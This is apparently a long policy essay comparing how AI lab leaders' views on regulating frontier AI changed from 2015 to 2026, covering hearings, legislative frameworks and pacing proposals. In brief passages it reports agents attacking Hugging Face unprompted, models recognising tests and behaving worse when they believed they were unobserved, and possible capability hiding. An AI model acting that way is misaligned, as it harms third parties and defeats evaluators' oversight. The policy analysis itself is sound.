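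4. Safeguards cost money, and the least careful developer can endanger everyone, so voluntary measures are not enough.
5. Nobody can stop the technology, because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on.
6. The law should therefore bind all frontier developers, and its demands should grow as the evidence does.

The fourth premise does the most to justify a law, because if it were false, careful companies could deal with the first three by themselves. Amodei's best illustration is the filter Anthropic runs to block help with biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. A competitor can save that money by having no filter, and the public bears the extra risk. This argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since someone who thinks Anthropic would drop its filter under pressure has even more reason to want a law.

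The first premise, that powerful AI may arrive soon, makes the case urgent. Amodei bases this premise on more than a decade in which models have improved steadily as developers added computing power and training. In January he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10 percent.

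Amodei's record as a forecaster is mixed. In early 2025 he said AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that this was largely true at Anthropic, but that the share was 20 to 40 percent at most other businesses. If he is too early again, the case for rules would be weaker but still valid, because a model can help with cyberattacks or pathogens long before it outperforms people at everything.

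The fifth premise is the most disputed. It is a reason for Anthropic to go on building, but the case for regulation doesn't depend on it. Without it, the other premises would support stricter measures, such as a halt. In January Amodei said that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable." At most, he proposed denying China advanced chips and using the resulting lead for "a slight moderation" in pace. Mowshowitz found it dismal that the responsible company would propose nothing more when it believed the technology might kill everyone.

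### From disclosure to the power to block

The January essay proposed remedies that were mild compared with the dangers it described. Anthropic would train Claude on a written "constitution" of values, examine its internal workings, monitor its behavior in use and publish any problems found. Governments would restrict chip exports and could require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders for pathogens. Amodei cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He wanted regulation of AI developers to start with transparency laws like those in California and New York, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

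In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026), a law scholar at the University of Texas, broadly approved of Amodei's essay. He praised Amodei's caution about evidence but reminded readers of his financial stake. Frazier wanted laws to include expiry dates and ways of measuring whether they worked.

Frazier mainly criticized Amodei for starting the essay with "powerful AI" but later blurring the distinction between it and ordinary, "boring" AI. Legislators who saw only excerpts might then regulate a customer service bot as if it were powerful AI. Frazier also doubted that exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue protects small firms, since start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them from higher compliance burdens.

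Five months later, in June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and explained why he had preferred it before. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic had found this with its own voluntary safety policy, where following a fixed list of requirements was very likely to mean putting most of the effort into things that turned out to matter little. He had expected disclosure to produce the evidence for a better law later.

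This history is too simple, because the June 2026 proposal largely returned to what Amodei had asked the Senate for three years earlier.

Amodei changed his mind mostly because of Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei took this as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. Extrapolating from this strong evidence of cyber risk, he expected biological risks to follow soon and serious loss of control perhaps not long after.

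Stewart's complaint about the burden of proof looks stronger in light of that essay. Amodei did raise his demands when the evidence came in, as he had promised. But he also wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. If both are true, a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts legislating will probably be too late.

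His model for regulation was the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Like planes, cars and drugs, AI was valuable but could kill large numbers of people if its makers were careless. Qualified outsiders should test the most powerful models for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research, which could make the other three worse

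Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks in one of these areas. The power would not extend to anything else, such as a model's political opinions, and the law would need protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He added that even this might not be enough if future systems resembled the raw material for nuclear weapons more than aeroplanes.

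He also answered people in the industry who say that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that the public is worried because the risks are real, not because chief executives have been "insufficiently Panglossian". He regarded public concern as democratic accountability working as it should, provided it led to solutions instead of anger and violence. Fortune (2026) reported that in a long post on X in August, he again denied that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom but accepted that there was a problem of trust.

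He is right that better slogans would not make a dangerous model safe. But his reply doesn't settle how much of the fear comes from what people have seen for themselves and how much from hearing executives like him.

### What Anthropic would put into law

The June essay came with a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds largely address Frazier's worry about boring AI, because the framework would not cover a company that only builds a product on someone else's model.

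These developers would have to test for the four risks, publish the results, and issue a report on their overall level of risk at least every six months. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, protect their models from theft, and let employees raise concerns without retaliation. At least one independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

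Anthropic offered several options for the power to block. In the main one, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

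The agency could then seek fines, ban the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies. They could also forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

This power is stronger than what OpenAI had proposed eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that they would revive accusations of self-interest.

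Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. A manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the regulator has certified the design. Under the framework, a developer could release a new model without prior approval, and the agency would step in only if it found one of the four violations. The evaluator must review the latest six-monthly risk report, so a new model could come out between reviews. Amodei's essay called for mandatory outside testing of models and for blocking those that fail, which sounds more like certification than the framework does.

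The framework also depends heavily on evaluators. If the agency may not use its own judgement, it can stop a dangerous model only when the developer or the evaluator finds the danger or one of them breaks the procedure. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and proposed public or pooled funding to build one.

Even good evaluators may struggle to test for loss of control, because a dangerous model might recognise the test and behave well enough to pass. Amodei had given this reason in January. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some of Anthropic's tests that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed no one was testing it. Tests for biological or cyber ability have a related problem if a model hides what it can do, though an evaluator can at least try to draw the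 ability out.

Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, states would keep control of subjects such as child safety, and obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. This makes the proposal less favorable to Anthropic than one that gave companies legal immunity in return for federal oversight.

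### Pace

In September Amodei abandoned part of his fifth premise. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to start making their models more capable at a slower rate. One reason was how quickly AI was now helping to build AI. The other was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He argued that calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

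Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Evaluators who can watch how a company trains a model rely less on final tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he had also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believed careful developers could make the risks very small, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely.

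In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's case for continuing to build now depends heavily on that belief. His January essay gave reasons for hope, such as progress in shaping models' characters and looking inside them, but it also explained at length why a developer could wrongly think it had succeeded.

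## Sam Altman's positions from 2015 to 2026

While Amodei asked more of government in 2026 than he had the year before, Altman came to ask for less. He proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but by 2026 he was telling Congress not to require approvals at all. The two men had started out close together. Altman wrote two blog posts about superhuman AI in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. He thanked the people who had read the drafts and singled out Amodei.

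### Before OpenAI

Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal read that line back to him eight years later. Altman thought a deadly engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that an AI system could wipe people out without malice, the way they wash bacteria off their hands, because almost any goal is easier to reach with resources that people are now using. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

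Altman proposed remedies in the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He wanted every government to regulate the development of such systems, and thought the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidents, but felt they were worth trying. He also wrote that AI could solve humanity's problems, but that this was "not the default case".

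Altman dismissed the fear that regulation would drive AI abroad, writing that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' large head start. Ten years later he was himself arguing that regulation would drive AI abroad, but by then China had competitive models and he put the American lead at "not a huge amount of time".

In June 2015 Altman told an audience at Airbnb that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), he also said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research, which suggests he was at least partly serious, though the first remark sounds like a joke. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

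### 2023: release early, inspect later

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Altman described the bad case for AI as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*).

A month later he published OpenAI's strategy, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Under it, the company would release steadily stronger systems so that it and everyone else could learn from the weaker ones, rather than having only "one shot to get it right". Altman wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. He also wrote that it would significantly change its approach if releases began to do more harm than good, but did not say how anyone would know when that had happened.

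In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite later date. He worried that even an honest company might keep waiting for a final proof of danger that never arrives. Altman's promise to change plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted was open to this complaint because OpenAI itself would decide when that had happened.

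On 22 May 2023, six days after his Senate testimony, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed giving part of that decision to someone else in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. It contains the most demanding rules Altman has signed. The three thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," they wrote.

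In "Governance of Superintelligence" (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. Tracking chips and electricity use would help it find these projects. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, which is similar to the managed pace Amodei asked for in 2026.

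They wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and might fail even then. This is hard to reconcile with the yearly limit on growth, because as long as training takes enormous data centres, inspectors who could enforce that limit could enforce a halt with much the same tools.

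### The turn towards access

By early 2025 Altman was writing more about who would get to use AI. In a February essay he suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of computing power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). He argued that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average but does not in itself guarantee more equality.

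OpenAI also revised its account of how AGI would arrive, from a single sudden breakthrough to a continuous series of improvements. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that the company cited its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as a case of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual method it now presented as a lesson learned.

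### The hearing of 8 May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Fortune described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He gave safety one short paragraph. He wrote that AGI's potential "won't be realized unless it's safe" and that its abilities would create "new risk areas", which he did not name. He believed the good would outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude.

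Altman did not read even that paragraph aloud. He said Cruz's opening remarks had inspired him to leave his script, and told a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis.

In the exchange that made news, Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Cruz had just brought up SB 1047, a California safety bill that he compared to a motor vehicle registry. The bill, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, would not have required developers to get state permission before a release.

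The introduction to Lima-Strong's transcript says that Altman applied the word to proposals that developers "vet their systems" before releasing them, but the exchange doesn't support this. Cruz asked about government approval, a much bigger demand than a company testing its own model, which OpenAI already did. Even if Altman was rejecting only government approval, he still reversed his position. He did not try to distinguish a good version of his 2023 licensing plan from the heavy-handed one Cruz described, and no senator at the hearing asked him about it.

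Altman also spent most of his explanation on issues other than safety checks before release. He said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and warned against uncompetitive rules on training data and obstacles to building chips and data centres. He gave a more relevant example later, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI's staff had an in-joke about announcing a great new product "not available in the EU", because models had to go through a long process there first.

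Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness to say yes or no to whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Cruz he was nervous about setting standards too early, and preferred that the industry work them out before a government body adopted them.

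Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of it going too far. He added that people board an aeroplane without doing the safety testing themselves. This is an odd example for his argument, since passengers can be relaxed partly because a regulator has certified the aircraft. A year later, Amodei used aviation to argue for a power to block models.

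Altman was open to some rules. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense, and told John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. He told Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite burdensome", and that he could accept a single light-touch federal framework.

Catastrophic risk hardly came up at the hearing. Senator Tim Sheehy joked about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Smith was the only witness to mention biological or nuclear weapons made with AI, in an answer about chip exports. John Fetterman came closest to the subject when he asked Altman about the singularity, the idea that AI will start improving itself and change the world beyond recognition. Altman called the prospect "tremendously exciting", but said he felt small next to it and that people should approach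 it "with humility and some caution". All four witnesses ran companies that sold AI or the equipment for it, and none of the others pressed Altman as Marcus had in 2023.

In written questions after the hearing, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reminded Altman of his prediction that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman in general, and asked whether the law should ban such persuasion. Altman replied, in answers printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, that OpenAI's systems had robust guardrails and no agenda, but he did not say whether he favoured a ban. He said more about standards than he had in person, telling Cantwell that NIST could advance the science of measuring what models can do and help reconcile different countries' safety frameworks. He also called OpenAI's work with the government's AI Safety Institute a good model for "a voluntary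 partnership".

### Gentle in June, catastrophic in November

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, a month after the hearing. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, but he added that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He had warned in 2015 that AI development might look slow and then run out of control, but he now thought that the takeoff was under way and that people would adapt.

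The essay addressed the danger with a two-step plan, which Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* quotes. The first step is to solve alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people really want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they are very good at holding people's attention and often bad for them.

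The order of the steps matters because giving everyone a superintelligence that nobody can control would be a disaster. In his essay, Altman is confident about the second step, distribution, but the first, control, is an unsolved research problem. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thinking but complained that he was trying to convince readers all would be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine", a view much like Altman's own in 2015.

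OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, was closer in tone to Altman's statements from 2023. It said the company treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI that can improve itself. "Obviously," it added, nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

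In 2023 Altman wanted an international inspectorate to check that developers met this condition. The November passage sets out the same condition but does not specify who would check it.

### 2026: incomes, rhetoric and approvals

OpenAI's white paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, dealt at length with money and work. It suggested creating a public wealth fund to give every American a stake in growth from AI, and shifting taxes from wages towards capital, since automation could shrink the payroll taxes that fund Social Security. It also suggested that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay.

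The safety proposals were less substantial but included some alarming premises. OpenAI wanted audits for a narrow set of the most capable models, systems for reporting incidents, and plans for containing a dangerous AI that nobody could recall, for instance because it could copy itself. In 2023 Altman had said developers should test for abilities such as self-copying before release. Planning for what to do once such a system is already loose is sensible, but it is no substitute for trying to prevent it.

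A few days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Altman responded in a blog post, asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and tactics of the argument over AI. He connected the attack with a critical article about him published that week. He also accepted that anxiety about AI was justified, and argued that safety required a society-wide response in addition to well-behaved models.

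Altman was entitled to ask for calm after an attack on his family's home, but it is hard to say which rhetoric he had in mind. If he meant personal attacks, the request is consistent with his own warnings about AI, but if he meant talk of extinction, it also applies to him, since few critics have used stronger language about AI than his phrase "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

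In early June, Altman returned to Washington. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with his message, who said he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to add scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. Stanciuc interpreted the visit as an effort to keep that testing voluntary.

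This account is second-hand, but it fits a proposal OpenAI published at about the same time, under which an outside evaluator could not block a release. Better-funded testers would be valuable, because a government needs to measure a danger to regulate it well. But if they found that a model could help someone build a weapon, they could only tell the company.

By late July, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman was talking about what comes after superintelligence. He said, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), that it was the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing".

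As of December 2026, Congress has not required the approvals Altman argued against. But the voluntary system has been more binding in practice than "voluntary" suggests. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### The case for his view

Altman has never set out his case against approvals in one place, but his essays and testimony contain a good one. It starts from the idea that nobody can find all of a model's faults in a laboratory, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. A company that works in secret for years and then releases an enormously powerful model has to get everything right at once. If it releases weak models early instead, it discovers the faults while they are still easy to fix, and schools, banks and governments get time to adjust.

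He also worries about concentrated power. A government that controls access to the most powerful technology in the world could favour its friends or keep the best systems for itself. Wide access means that no company or state has a monopoly on them.

Approval cannot keep dangerous abilities away from everyone. When Klobuchar asked about deepfakes, Altman said he did not believe anyone could stop people generating them, because anyone can download capable models. He wanted limits on mass distribution and a public that expects fakes. In November 2025, OpenAI made the general point by comparing AI to the internet, which became tolerably safe through a whole field of cybersecurity work rather than any single law or company. If hostile users will get the technology anyway, a delay mostly holds back the defenders.

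Delaying a model's release has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Europeans wait months for products Americans already have. If a model can help a doctor or a scientist, people miss out on that help during each month of review, and a foreign competitor that faces no review may win the customers.

The case for early release is strong for most of what AI does, but much weaker for the disasters Altman himself has warned about. People can learn from a release only if they survive its mistakes, and a model that helps someone start a pandemic might do its damage before anyone can learn from it. Resilience also takes time to build. A city can teach its residents to distrust strange phone calls within a year or two, but it can't stockpile a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet. An approval rule limited to a few models and a few extreme dangers, much like what Altman proposed in 2023, would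 preserve most of the benefits of early release.

His supporters can fairly reply that a rule about public release would miss some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so such a rule would not have stopped them. But that is a reason to supervise development as well as release, and it doesn't support voluntary testing.

### Why the position changed

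Altman could say that he has hardly changed, but his own forecast makes that harder to defend. In 2023 he wanted licences only for systems much stronger than those on sale, and in 2025 he was defending the freedom to release ordinary products. By then, however, he had stopped asking for a new agency. If AGI will arrive by January 2029, as he forecast, and an agency takes several years to set up, 2025 was about the time to start.

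Altman's support for rules may have fallen because of what he learned about governments. Watching Europe delay his products may have convinced him that a licensing agency would be slower and clumsier than he had imagined. A lower estimate of the danger explains the change less well. OpenAI's experience had persuaded it that progress is gradual and that people adapt, and Altman told Schatz that he had learned more about how the world works. But OpenAI still called the risk potentially catastrophic six months after the hearing, and Altman had already argued for gradual release in February 2023, three months before he asked for licences. If he had come to see less danger, bad news should have raised his estimate again, yet he did not change his position when Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries in software security persuaded Amodei to ask for a power to block models.

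A second possibility is that he adapted to the people in power. Trump's administration wanted to remove obstacles to AI, and Cruz ran the committee. If Altman was adapting, he should change his tone most in Washington, keep his warnings for other audiences, and become keener on rules if the government does. Much of this fits. The hearing in May was about beating China, while the talk of catastrophe appeared on OpenAI's website. In the written answers, Schatz asked whether OpenAI maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden, and Altman replied only that the company "continues to prioritize" safe development. Asked the same about the commitments from an international summit in Seoul, he said that OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them. But politics can't fully explain the change, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president, and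 Amodei dealt with the same administration as Altman and asked it for more.

If commercial interest explains Altman's positions, he should support rules while they are distant or fall on someone else, and resist them as they get close to OpenAI's own products. This explanation fits the record best. He asked for an agency in 2015, when he had no frontier lab, and for licences in 2023 that would have exempted everything OpenAI sold. By May 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users and AGI was supposedly a few years off, he called requiring approval disastrous. He still favours public spending on tests that cannot stop a release. While arguing that America had to win with its products, he told Schmitt, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit".

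There is also evidence against this explanation. A company interested only in profit had little reason to suggest higher taxes on capital or raise the possibility that the whole field should slow down, although neither suggestion has hurt OpenAI so far. Anthropic also sells frontier models and came to the opposite conclusion about approvals, so having a product to protect does not determine what an executive will ask for.

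The three explanations are hard to separate because OpenAI's growth, Trump's return and two more years of experience all came at the same time. Commercial interest and politics explain the timing of Altman's turn against approvals better than any discovery about AI does. Even the calls for oversight that lab leaders made in September 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because "oversight" can mean almost anything. It would be much more informative if Altman backed a law that let a public body hold back an OpenAI model that was ready to sell, at a time when the White House did not want such a law.

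## Other lab leaders and the joint letters of 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a rule, voluntary at first, that would let someone outside a company hold back a finished model. Altman had previously asked for roughly the same thing but had stopped.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He thought frontier models already posed a problem for cybersecurity and might soon pose nuclear and biological dangers. Later, he thought, developers would have to keep control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He was confident that researchers could solve these problems given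 enough time, but thought the race between companies and between countries was leaving them too little.

His remedy is a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA and generally have to join it. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis's version for AI would work like this:

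1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The lab gives the body access to each such model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model with federal agencies and the US National Labs. They look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
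4. Once the testing has proved "effective and robust", it becomes compulsory, and a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
5. After release, the lab works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses that turn up.

The industry would pay most of the cost, which would be high because the body would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Labs would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

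The voluntary stage would change little, because Trump's executive order in June had already asked companies for up to 30 days of government testing, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let the government test their models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The compulsory stage would be a much bigger change because it would require approval before release. Altman had called a "heavy-handed" form of such approval disastrous a year earlier. In one respect, this stage is also stricter than Anthropic's framework, which lets a developer release a model without asking first. But Hassabis did not specify who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the labs have a large say, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

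Hassabis would identify frontier models by what they can do, whereas Anthropic's framework starts from how much computation went into training them. His method looks better on recent evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). As Altman told the Senate in 2023, a fixed computation threshold goes out of date when algorithms improve. A threshold based on test scores avoids that problem, but a developer could escape review by training its model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis expected labs to want the frontier label for its prestige, but they may want it less once it means a regulator can block them.

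The rules would cover frontier models from any country, including those that anyone can download. They would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that gives its model away on a foreign website, because it may not care about access to the US market.

Hassabis devoted only half a sentence to the slowdown, writing that the system could become stricter if the situation demanded it, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say what would make it necessary, how long it would last or how anyone would verify it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, put the idea in its opening sentence.

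Still, a federally supervised body would help with antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree among themselves to hold back a product. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could more easily give antitrust protection to a body like Hassabis's than to a private agreement between chief executives.

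Jack Clark of Anthropic called the framework "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He was right about testing, but the three lab heads differ over what should happen when a model fails a test.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A standards body, with federal agencies and National Labs | The developer and independent evaluators, some working inside the company | The Commerce Department and outside evaluators, by agreement with the developer |
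| Who can block a release | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails could not enter the US market | A government agency, on set grounds and perhaps only through a court | The developer |
| What triggers a slowdown | A serious enough situation, with no threshold given | AI close to taking over its own development; he wants a slower pace already | Nothing specified, though in September he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" |

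They also disagree about who should hold power over AI internationally. TechRound compared what the three said at a gathering in June. Amodei wanted the United States and its democratic allies to set standards and isolate adversaries such as China. Altman argued for broad access and warned against concentrating power. Hassabis wanted an international technical body, but in his July essay he proposed an American one that other countries might later join.

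### Musk, Zuckerberg and Microsoft

Elon Musk has been warning about AI for longer than any other current lab head. In 2014 he said, "We are summoning the demon." Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes the remark beside later warnings from Altman and Amodei. In March 2023, the same month he registered xAI in Nevada, Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, which also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and no major lab paused training.

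When Elon Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be one that wants to understand the universe, because it would find humanity more interesting than an empty planet. This is a weak basis for safety, since a system that finds people interesting might want to study them without wanting to obey them or leave them alone. His support for regulation was more concrete. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI opposed, even though it would probably have applied to xAI too.

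Mark Zuckerberg is concerned with who gets to use superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short essay from July 2025, he wrote that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence of their own to help with their goals. By contrast, he said, others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on handouts. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download, a notable retreat for the best-known American advocate of open models.

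Zuckerberg's plan helps if the danger is a company or government with a monopoly on superintelligence. It does much less about loss of control, since giving a billion people a copy of a system that its makers cannot correct does not make it correctable. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published the month before Zuckerberg's plan, at least put solving alignment first. Zuckerberg held the same position a year later, when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Semafor reported that he was also surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

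Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) for very capable systems that stay within set limits and serve people, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. In September 2026, Microsoft turned this idea into a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

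The rule about failing addresses what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack. But developers still have to get models to follow the code, and Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. It planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave similar advice to companies that use AI. According to The Next Web, he thought they should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. These are ordinary corporate security measures, which a firm can adopt without first deciding whether AI could cause extinction.

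### The letters before July

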